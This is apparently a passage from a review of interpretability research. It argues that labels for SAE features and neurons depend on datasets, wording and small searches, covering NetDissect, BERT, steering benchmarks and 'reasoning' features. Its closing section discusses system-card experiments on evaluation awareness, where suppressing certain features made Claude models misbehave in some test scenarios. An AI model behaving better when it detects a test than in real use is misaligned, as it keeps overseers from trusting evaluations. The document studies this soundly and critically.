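*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early demonstration of how much labels depend on the data. It studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and labelled the network's neurons with a method called NetDissect. NetDissect uses images in which people have marked the objects, and names each neuron after the concept whose marked areas overlap most with the areas that activate the neuron. The paper labelled the neurons twice, once with the ADE20k dataset (about 20,000 images) and once with the Pascal dataset (about 10,000).

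Of 123 neurons, about half got very different labels from the two datasets. The main text of the paper gives the number as 60 and the appendix as 69. The higher number is 56% of the neurons, which is also the figure in the slides that Ramaswamy (2023) prepared for the conference. Some of the labels, with their overlap scores:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
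| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the labels of neurons 9 and 435 as similar and the rest as very different. The scores for "tent" and "washer" are barely above 0.04, the usual minimum for a label. These concepts probably became labels because ADE20k has none that fit better.

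Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the labels differed because these neurons respond to several things and each dataset brought out a different one. Only 7 of the 69 neurons had an overlap above 0.04 with both of their labels. Some of the others may respond to something that neither dataset has a name for, as with the V-shape neuron that seems to detect cats or cars.

Linear classifiers had the same problem. For each of 32 concepts that were fairly common in both datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset on the network's activations. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Two classifiers can therefore both detect boxes or rocks while using almost entirely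 different information.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the images cause this. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. These differences also affected explanations of the network's decisions. When the researchers used ADE20k to find which concepts made the network choose "cornfield", the top concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight. With Pascal, they were tire, sky, dog, water and signboard.

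This was a single image network, and its neurons may behave differently from SAE features. But both datasets had thousands of images and a long list of concepts, so there is little reason to expect more stable labels from 30 texts and three categories.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Labels can change with the dataset even when nobody chooses categories beforehand. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model from Google that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. The sentences came from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

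Neuron 221's top sentences had a different obvious theme in each of three datasets. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists would have been confident about the label.

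Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for patterns in lists of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Lists for random directions in the vector space had patterns about as often as those for neurons, at 82%. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron or direction for anything in particular.

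They suggest three causes. First, each source covers only a small part of the possible sentences, and BERT represents the sources in different regions of its vector space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from source to source. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten are often neighbours and share a theme whatever the direction means. Third, people tend to see patterns that aren't there. The most generous annotator found 1.6 patterns per list and the strictest found 0.56.

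Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four. Although 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, most of the relationships found in one source did not hold in all the others.

SAE features should be less prone to this illusion because they can be inactive. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so there will always be ten top sentences, even in a source unrelated to the neuron's meaning. But dense SAE features are more like BERT's neurons, especially the pairs whose meaning seems to change from text to text.

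### One label for many features

A label can also be accurate but not specific enough. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand for their study of feature circuits. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. According to the notes accompanying the labels, some of these were active on plural nouns in algebra, some in scientific texts and some in several languages, and others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

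McCann expresses the loss in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplies 6.65 on average. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between about seven features.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a search in a single SAE. The 722 features come from two models and many layers, and the same concept may well have a feature in each layer. "Plural nouns" alone appears in 18 layers. Marks and colleagues were also studying how models match verbs to their subjects, so they came across many features for plural nouns. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more but didn't test this.

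Naming features after categories makes the overlap far worse. If a search with four categories produces 400 candidates, each label applies to 100 features on average. A label then gives at most 2 of the 8.6 bits needed to identify a feature. Features that share a label will look like repeats of one concept, although they may include features for particular words, tone, subject matter and perhaps the category itself.

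Standard label checks don't detect this. They usually test whether someone who knows the label can predict which texts activate the feature, and a vague label can pass that test for every feature that shares it.

### Labels from datasets that steer the model

The best argument for taking labels from existing categories comes from steering. In steering, a researcher raises a feature's activation while the model is writing. If raising a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is some evidence for the label that doesn't depend on the original texts.

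SAEs did badly in the first such tests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAE features averaged 0.165, compared with 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, and 0.894 for telling the model to include the concept.

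Wu and colleagues also chose features with labelled texts, which is essentially a search with contrasting texts. For each concept, they took 72 machine-written texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't, and picked the feature whose maximum activation in each text separated the two sets with the highest AUC. These features detected the concept in new texts much better than the features that originally had the label, with an average AUC of 0.917 compared with 0.695. But they were no better at steering, with a score of 0.157. A classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.914, so a feature could have detected most of these concepts by responding to typical vocabulary.

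In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reported much better results with labels from a dataset. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they calculated how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the feature predicts the tag. Their score is a version of F1 that assumes a fixed share π of posts with the tag:

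F1 = 2t / [2t + f(1 − π)/π + (1 − t)]

Here t is the share of tagged posts in which the feature is active often enough to count, and f is the same share for untagged posts. Jørgensen and Hansen set π to 0.001 after some tuning, a value that penalizes false matches heavily. With this setting, the deception feature from the base-rate example would again score only 0.08.

Jørgensen and Hansen discarded tags with too few posts and features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several forums, the steering scores of these pairs came close to LoRA's but stayed below prompting's. Filtering features by their effect on the output made little difference, so matching features with tags was enough to find many that steer the model. They argue that steering avoids the illusion found in BERT because it tests what a feature does, not just which texts in one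 dataset activate it.

This is good evidence that a label from a list of human categories can be right. It is much weaker evidence about labels from a small search. Each feature could match any of a forum's more common tags, with at least 50 posts per tag, so the right label was far more likely to be among the options than it would be with three or four categories. Jørgensen and Hansen could also reject any pair that fitted badly. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of their 500 concepts, whether or not a good one existed, and a researcher who begins with the category "deception" is in the same position.

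The two steering results are also hard to compare directly because topics like baseball or dinosaurs are simpler than many of the automatic labels in AxBench. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, they couldn't steer the model well.

Steering also tests only a feature's decoder direction, not the encoder, which determines which texts activate the feature. A feature could make the model write about baseball and still activate on many texts about other things, so successful steering does not remove the base-rate problem.

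Some of the matched labels were still slightly off. When Jørgensen and Hansen raised the "training" feature and asked for a picture of a house made of text characters, the model filled it with the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth. Raising the "equipment" feature turned advice on eco-friendly holidays into advice about shoes. With the "cavalry" feature, an answer about a chicken that is ready to eat became partly about a horse. The judge gave all three answers a zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this too strict in the first and third cases because the topics are so close. But the answers would also make sense if the features stood for muscle growth, shoes and horses, and were labelled with the nearest available tag.

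## Tests of whether features follow a category's meaning or its wording

A feature that makes a model write about shoes is slightly mislabeled as "equipment", but it is a bigger mistake to name a feature after an idea when the feature responds only to the words people usually use to express it. To check for this, a researcher can express the idea in other words to see whether the feature is still active, then use the usual words without the idea to see whether it stays inactive. Two projects from 2026 ran tests of this kind: a small series of posts on the forum LessWrong about everyday categories of text, and the study of "reasoning" features by Ma and colleagues.

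### Specialist features in GPT-2 Small

The GPT-2 study described earlier, the first part of the LessWrong series, compared seven categories of short text: Python code, web addresses, mathematics, languages other than English, social media posts, formal prose and conversation. A typical formal text describes a defendant pleading not guilty, and a typical conversational one describes a cat knocking things off the table. The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and used SAEs with 24,576 features at four of its 12 layers.

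In this series, a category's specialists are the features with the highest scores for that category. The score is the count described earlier, with a threshold of 5.0, so a feature that reaches 5.0 on nine of the ten formal sentences and on two texts from other categories scores 9 − 2 = 7.

The most active features nearly always had existing labels that fitted the texts, but some of these labels fitted the symbols in the texts rather than the subject. For example, one layer 6 feature that was highly active on mathematics had labels about special characters and carets (the ^ sign). The most selective specialist features were those for Python, mathematics and social media, which are also the categories with the most distinctive symbols.

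The five most active features accounted for only about 3–10% of the total activation, so someone who looks only at them sees very little of the model's response to a text. The author also reports that the top feature changed from layer to layer, which was inevitable because each layer has its own SAE with its own feature numbering.

### The same ideas in other words

To separate subject from symbols, the author used a language model to help write 241 matched sets of texts. Most sets express the same idea in three forms, as in these examples from *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third part of the series:

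| Category | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematics | 8-3 | Eight minus three | Three less than eight |
| Python | for i in range(10): | Loop through numbers zero to nine | none |
| Social media | omg that's so funny (with emojis) | omg thats so funny | That's very funny |
| Formal | Pursuant to Article 12, Section 3 of the aforementioned statute | According to Article 12, Section 3 of the law | Based on what the law says |
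| Conversation | I'm planning a trip to Japan | He's planning a trip to Japan | There are plans for a trip to Japan |
| Not English | Buenos días | Bonjour | Guten Morgen |

The author first tested the specialist features from the first search on the new texts. Most were barely active, even on texts from their own category. The exceptions were mainly features for texts full of unusual symbols, such as posts with emojis and formulas in mathematical notation. So most of the features that had looked selective were responding to the particular wording of the texts used to find them.

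The author then searched separately for each form of each topic. The contrast set left out the other forms of the same topic, so a feature would not lose points for responding to subtraction in every form. To compare two forms of a topic, the author calculated the Jaccard similarity of their top five specialists, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The mean was 0.13. Two lists of five that share one feature have a similarity of 0.11, so two forms of the same topic shared about one specialist out of five on average. In simple mathematics, the top specialist was feature 7029 for symbols and feature 4163 for both of the forms in words. Their scores were similar, at 33 for the symbols and 31 and 29 for the words. The author concludes that specialists detect syntax rather than meaning.

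This conclusion is too strong. The author compares the overlap with 1, the value for perfect detectors of meaning, but not with chance. Two random lists of five from 24,576 features would almost never share a feature. Cutting the lists at five also lowers the overlap, because a feature that ranks third for one form and sixth for another counts as not shared. Feature 4163 does carry over from one phrasing to another, although it may just respond to number words, which both phrasings contain.

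A more serious problem is that most of these categories are defined by style or language rather than meaning. "Formal" is a way of writing, so the plain version of a formal sentence no longer belongs to the category, and a good feature for formal prose should stop responding to it. The same is true of a social media post without its slang and emojis. A feature for Spanish should not respond to German, even when the two greetings mean the same thing. Only mathematics and Python provide a clean test, because their texts can be reworded and still belong to the category. For example, "eight minus three" is still a subtraction.

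GPT-2 Small may also have learned little arithmetic for its features to represent. It continued "2+2" with "+2+2+2+2+2" and got almost none of the problems right. It might well treat "2+2" and "two plus two" as unrelated strings.

### Whole profiles and topics

The results differed when the author compared whole profiles, meaning the activation values of all 24,576 features. The cosine similarity between two profiles, which is 0 if they have no active features in common, averaged 0.50 for different forms of the same topic and 0.14 for different topics. The author suggests that, in models, a few selective features respond to symbols and wording, while a broad pattern across thousands of others represents the meaning.

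Something other than meaning could explain the large gap between 0.50 and 0.14. Many of the rewritten texts keep most of the original words. "I'm planning a trip to Japan" and "He's planning a trip to Japan" differ only in their first word, so their profiles would be similar even if every feature responded to single words. Texts on the same topic also tend to have similar lengths and grammar. Separating the effects of meaning and wording would also require texts that share their wording but differ in topic, which the matched sets were not designed to provide.

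The third part of the series includes a stricter measure, the silhouette score, which compares a text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the texts by topic scored higher than grouping them by form, but only by 0.04 in GPT-2.

### The same test on Gemma 2 9B

The third part repeats the analysis with Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and answered all of the earlier arithmetic problems correctly. Its specialists overlapped only slightly more across forms than GPT-2's did in the same analysis, with a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.18 compared with 0.15. Of the 19 pairs of forms, seven shared no specialists in Gemma and six shared none in GPT-2. Weak arithmetic is therefore probably not the main reason for the low overlap.

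When features were ranked by activation instead of selectivity, about 60% of Gemma's top 20 for one form of a topic were also in the top 20 for another form of the same topic, compared with 19% in GPT-2. Gemma's whole profiles were also more alike within topics than between them. The post gives these similarities as 0.83 and 0.70 in its table and as 0.93 and 0.80 in its text, but the gap is 0.13 either way.

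Differences between the SAEs could explain much of this. A text activated 7–38% of the features in the Gemma SAEs but about 1% of those in the GPT-2 SAEs. The more features each text activates, the more any two texts will share, whatever they are about. The author also used the same threshold of 5.0 for all the SAEs, although their activation values are not on a common scale.

In another test, the author switched off specialist features to see whether the models' answers changed. The largest effects were for languages. Switching off the features for Spanish at layer 37 changed about 91% of Gemma's answers, and switching off those for German at layer 10 changed about 58% of GPT-2's. For formal English, almost no answers changed at any layer. These results are the extremes of the many combinations tested. Most combinations had no clear effect, but the language results show that a feature for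 the form of a text can strongly affect what the model writes.

In the first two parts, the author expressed low confidence that the findings would apply to more modern models. In the third part, the author raised this to moderate, based on one more model. For anyone searching with a few texts, the most useful result is probably that most of the first specialists failed on new texts from their own categories.

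### What would count as a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues tested the label "reasoning features", which several groups have given to SAE features that differ between chains of thought and ordinary text. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes out, which often helps it solve problems. But chains of thought are also full of phrases like "Wait", "So" and "First, I need to", and a feature for any of these phrases would separate the two kinds of text as well as a feature for reasoning would.

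Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be active on reasoning in many fields and much less active on other text. It must not activate on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must stay active when the same reasoning is reworded.

### Why a sparse code may keep the cue and lose the rest

Before their experiments, they give a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Suppose the model's activation vector on a piece of reasoning is

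h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything about the reasoning that varies from case to case, and b sets its strength. The average squared length of g is 1, and g spreads evenly over m other directions. All the directions are at right angles to one another, and the SAE's dictionary contains every one of them, so the dictionary is ideal.

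The SAE's code z then minimises the sum of the squared error and the sparsity penalty:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where ĥ is the vector that the code rebuilds. Because the directions are at right angles, the best value for each can be worked out separately. It is the true value moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the true value is smaller than that. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it loses only λ/2. The variable part has a typical value of just b/√m in each of its directions. If this is well below λ/2, nearly all of the variable part disappears.

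For example, let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.2, so that every value loses 0.1. The cue then keeps 0.9 of its strength, or 81% of its squared length. For the variable part, the result depends on m:

| Number of directions (m) | Typical value in each | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.04% |

Ma and colleagues prove that the squared length kept is, on average, at most

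b² √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

so it falls exponentially as m grows. They prove a weaker limit for top-k SAEs, which keep at most a share (k/m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2) of the variable part. With 10 active features and 900 directions, that is 19%.

This loss comes from the number of directions involved and occurs even with a perfect dictionary. It differs from absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs.

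The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue. If the model had a separate direction for all reasoning, an SAE could represent it as efficiently as the word "wait", and by the same proof that direction should survive. The theorem shows how a search could find only cues, but experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in real models. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and acknowledge that it does not fully describe how SAEs train.

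### How the candidates were chosen

They took reasoning texts from two collections and contrasting texts from the Pile. The first collection, s1K-1.1, contains solutions by Gemini and DeepSeek models to 1,000 difficult mathematics problems. The second has about 6,000 questions on a wide range of subjects, with written-out reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to at most 64 tokens, and ranked the features by Cohen's d, using each feature's maximum activation in a text. From the top 100, they kept as candidates the features with a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They did this in 22 configurations, which covered six models from the Gemma and Llama families and differed in model, layer, collection or ranking score.

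With this contrast, almost any difference between a mathematical solution and a web page can produce a candidate feature, including the subject, the format and the use of "I". Cutting the texts at 64 tokens makes cues more prominent, because the opening of a long solution often just restates the problem and announces a plan. A loose contrast is fair because Ma and colleagues wanted to test a common practice, but their results are weaker evidence of what a search with closely matched texts would find.

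Many of the candidate features also separated the texts poorly. In one configuration with Gemma 3 4B, the 100 best features had a mean AUC of only 0.67.

The choice of collection strongly affected which features were selected. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the lists of 100 candidates from mathematics and from general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similarly small overlap, of 12–18%, between the features for different families of spatial reasoning tasks, and suggests that models use largely separate features for them. Models may also use largely separate features for mathematics and general questions, but the overlap would be just as small if the two collections only differed in their typical phrases.

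### Inserting typical words into ordinary text

In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether a few typical words are enough to activate a candidate feature. For each feature, they listed the tokens and short phrases with the highest mean activation in the reasoning texts. They then inserted some of these into 500 64-token passages of ordinary text. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting two-word phrases. They compared the results with 500 unaltered passages and classified each feature by the largest of the eight effects.

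The last column of the table shows how often a passage with inserted words would have a higher activation than an unaltered one, assuming normally distributed activations:

| Class | Cohen's d | Inserted passage higher |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | at least 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 56%, or uncertain |

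In the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. In the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ranking scores, 43–96% did.

Noise can explain only a small part of these figures, even though they use the largest of eight effects for each feature. With 500 passages on each side, a feature that the insertions did not affect would have less than a 1% chance of reaching a d of 0.2 in any of the eight comparisons. The "weakly token-driven" class is a bigger problem. Its features have higher activation in only 56–64% of pairwise comparisons, so the inserted tokens explain little of their behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, 56% of the candidates from mathematics and 43% of those from general questions counted as token-driven to some degree, but the effect was large for only 2% and 1%, respectively.

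Even when insertion has a substantial effect, reasoning texts may have a larger one. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the paper gives these activation values for candidates from the mathematics collection:

| Texts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary passages with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning texts | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Ma and colleagues describe the inserted tokens as bringing activation up to the level of reasoning texts. This is true of the mean, which rises 94% of the way to that level, but the median rises only 36% of the way. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the mean, so the median better represents a typical candidate feature.

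### Counterexamples written by a language model

Insertion did not noticeably affect the remaining features, so Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of them per configuration using texts written by Gemini 3 Pro. They showed Gemini a feature's top tokens and some texts that strongly activated it, and asked what pattern the feature might respond to. Gemini then wrote five texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and five with reasoning but without the pattern.

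A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. A text with reasoning counted as a false negative if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini could revise its guess and try again for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

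In some convincing examples, features followed wording rather than meaning. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was strongly active on the opening of a word problem about sharing cookies among friends. It was just as active on a text that began "First, I need to wipe the table", but it did not respond to a solution of the cookie problem without the phrase "First, I need to". Another feature responded to words like "separately" and "individually", whether the text was about multiplying 63 by 400 or packing fragile china.

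None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 tested in the others. Gemini needed only one or two rounds for 75% of the 153 features for which the paper reports the number of rounds.

Other examples are open to dispute. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet one of their false positives is about someone who needs to hide from guards and reach a ventilation shaft, which sounds like a plan. One false negative states that the ethical risks of AI are greatest when developers collect data, which seems to contain no reasoning for the feature to detect.

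The test is also strict, because three failures of each kind are enough to reject a feature and Gemini gets up to 50 attempts at each. A feature for words starting with S that misses "short" because of absorption could fail in the same way, even though it is right about most words. A feature that this test rejects might still be good enough as a rough indicator of reasoning.

Neither the main text nor the appendices include a positive control, so it is unclear whether any feature can pass the test. Such a control would put a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text, through the same rounds. If that feature also failed, the result of zero out of 374 would reflect the strictness of the test as much as the nature of reasoning features. Without this control, the individual counterexamples are better evidence than the overall count.

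The results also apply only to single features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many features, none of which would pass the tests on its own.

### A steering result that is not minimal

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the top three candidates from the mathematics collection. They added each feature's direction to the model's activations at twice the feature's maximum value. They then tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in science:

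| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues call these changes "minimal" in the abstract and report "little effect" in the conference page's summary for general readers. Both descriptions understate the fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA. Its questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, and a model that scores well below this is presumably often failing to give a usable answer. The AIME results are less clear because the test has so few problems. The three scores correspond to six, three and eight correct answers, compared with eight without steering.

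The losses are not evidence that the features take part in reasoning either. Adding a vector this large in almost any direction might harm the model, and the experiment didn't test a random vector of the same size for comparison. Ma and colleagues treat the steering experiment as a supplement and don't consider steering a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

### The case for reasoning features

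The researchers who reported reasoning features had evidence beyond a difference in activation. Ma and colleagues report that Venhoff and colleagues (2025) and two other groups found that steering with such features made models reason at greater length and with more confidence. Galichin and colleagues (2025) instead started from a list of words typical of reasoning and looked for features that were selectively active on them. They reported that steering with some of these features made the model perform worse.

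Arguably, the words are also part of the reasoning. A model that reasons in writing uses its own earlier text in later steps, so writing "wait" at the right moment may lead it to check its work. When Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) inserted "wait" in place of the marker that ends a model's reasoning, accuracy rose substantially on problems like those in AIME. A feature that makes the model write "wait" could therefore help it correct mistakes, even if the feature is also active on text about someone waiting for a bus.

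Ma and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same finding. They argue that if inserting a single word can raise scores, a higher score after steering doesn't show that a feature represents reasoning. But they accept that particular words can be part of how models reason, and that the features remain useful for steering.

Much of the dispute is about what the label should mean. If a reasoning feature is one that makes a model reason for longer, the steering results of Venhoff and others support the label, and inserting words into web pages does little to challenge it. Labels in a feature search usually make a stronger claim, that the feature distinguishes reasoning from text that merely sounds like it. Ma and colleagues' evidence against that claim is strong for the features that respond to a fixed phrase and weaker for the rest.

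Ma and colleagues tested an SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, partly on reasoning texts, for a Llama model that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning. But they selected candidate features with their own contrast, so their results don't directly apply to the features that Galichin and colleagues reported. With the general questions, inserting words also had a smaller average effect on this SAE's features than in any other main configuration (Cohen's d of 0.52).

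### Later studies

Later work has not settled the question. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three highly active features that it links to chains of thought. The model then used much less mathematical formatting and almost never put its final answer in the usual box. Suppressing one of the features made the output longer. The paper concludes that models do not handle reasoning and formatting separately, but the formatting results would fit equally well if the three features were mainly about format.

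Other researchers now make more modest claims. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used a reward signal to form its two classes and ranked features by difference of means. It describes two features. One responds to mathematical symbols and words like "matrix", and the other responds to common function words and words like "think" and "remember". The paper labels both features by the text they respond to and does not claim that they cause reasoning.

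Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Beyond Token Scale*. They agree with the criticism but try to fix the problem by changing the SAE itself. They argue that SAEs learn so many features for wording because they are trained to reconstruct activations at single tokens, so they trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Activations should therefore be averaged before encoding with these SAEs, which would be a mistake with ordinary ones. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average for the same passage, while Cross-Chunk predicts the average for a neighbouring passage, where knowing the subject should help more than knowing the exact words.

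Wang and colleagues compared these with two token-level SAEs on the language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They searched each SAE for features matching five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking (giving up one approach and trying another). They scored a feature by how much more often it was active on the target kind than on any other kind or on ordinary text. They checked their choices on separate texts, then fixed each feature's activation threshold before the final tests.

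These tests used texts rewritten to remove the typical words but keep the reasoning, or to keep the words but remove the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the backtracking texts that had lost words like "wait", while the features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. Yet one of the token-level SAEs had the best detection rate on the original reasoning texts, so testing only on ordinary examples would have made it look like the best choice.

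For standard SAEs, this supports Ma and colleagues with a simpler test that involved no repeated search for counterexamples. It also suggests that a single feature can follow a kind of reasoning through changes of wording if the SAE learns from longer passages. However, the Mean-Chunk feature still missed a third of the texts, and nobody has tested it with a repeated search for counterexamples like Gemini's. The model also didn't write the test texts, so the test measures whether the feature recognises backtracking in text the model reads. The model might not use the feature when it changes its own approach.

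Wang and colleagues also estimated what share of all features respond to meaning. They drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and looked at ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain. In a standard BatchTopK SAE, 17.2% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. The share among active features may be higher, because these percentages include any sampled features that had too few activating texts to judge. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the features that a search could find in a standard SAE do not respond to meaning.

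## Labels for deception, emotion and awareness of testing

Wrong labels do the most damage when people use them to support claims about what a model intends, feels or knows. For example, readers might conclude that a model is lying because a feature labelled "deception" is active while the model answers a question. Anthropic now reports evidence of this kind in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that it publishes with new models. Other researchers have used similar labels to argue about whether models have emotions or might be conscious.

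### Awareness of testing

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the company's researchers looked for signs of such recognition inside the model before releasing it. They ran an early version and the final version of the model on several sets of texts and looked for the SAE features whose average activation had risen most between the two, without choosing a category first. Some of the texts were invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence. Anthropic labelled four of the features that rose most on these scenarios "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". It based the labels on example texts that activate the features and on the words that the features make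 more likely.

These labels seem right as descriptions of the text, since the scenarios are invented. Calling the features signs of "evaluation awareness" is a stronger claim, because a model could detect that an email reads like fiction without inferring that anyone is testing it. The same top-ten lists also contained features for word fragments and for colons in structured data, and the feature that rose most on scenarios about financial crime was labelled "sexual/NSFW roleplay". The researchers concentrated on the features that fitted another observation, that the model mentioned being tested increasingly often as training went on.

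They then suppressed the four features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They did the same with six other features (one labelled "living in a simulation or dream") and with four directions derived from pairs of short prompts. One pair contrasted the sentence "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user" with a version in which the AI is undergoing testing via a simulated conversation. They subtracted the model's activations at the last token of one from those at the last token of the other. The other pairs contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one, a hypothetical situation with the current one, and a sentence about testing with no such sentence. With only one pair per direction, accidental differences between the prompts aren't averaged out. In the first pair, for example, testing and simulation appear together, so their effects can't be separated.

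On 100 of the invented scenarios, the unaltered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the features or directions made it mention testing less, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features just as strongly never made it misbehave, so the effect of the chosen features is probably not just damage from steering. This control is weaker for the directions from prompt pairs, because their strengths varied. Misbehaviour rose only slightly on scenarios about research sabotage and stayed at zero on those about financial crime.

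Anthropic concludes that awareness of testing explains part of the model's good behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their directions might mix this awareness with ethical behaviour, but they think this is unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features' example texts seem to be about good or bad conduct.

The label "general suspicion" also fits these results. A less suspicious model would be easier to lead into harmful requests, which was the main change when the researchers repeated the experiment in longer simulated conversations. The choice of label matters for safety because if the features detect tests, the model may behave worse in real use. But features that detect anything suspicious should also be active when a real user attempts fraud, so the good test results should carry over.

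Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions a similar possibility, that the model considers whether it is in a test simply as part of recognising misuse. The experiments on this model also had a better control, using directions from pairs of sentences with irrelevant content, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Of four directions for awareness of testing, only the one from the testing-and-simulation pair clearly increased misbehaviour. A direction averaged over varied prompts about evaluation had a much smaller effect. If awareness of testing caused the increase, one might expect the averaged direction to work at least as well, because averaging removes the quirks of single pairs.

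Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two ways of measuring awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One was a direction based on machine-written pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, with only one prompt in each pair stating that it is a test. The other was an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. The two measures agreed only weakly, although in some cases both clearly flagged the same conversation.

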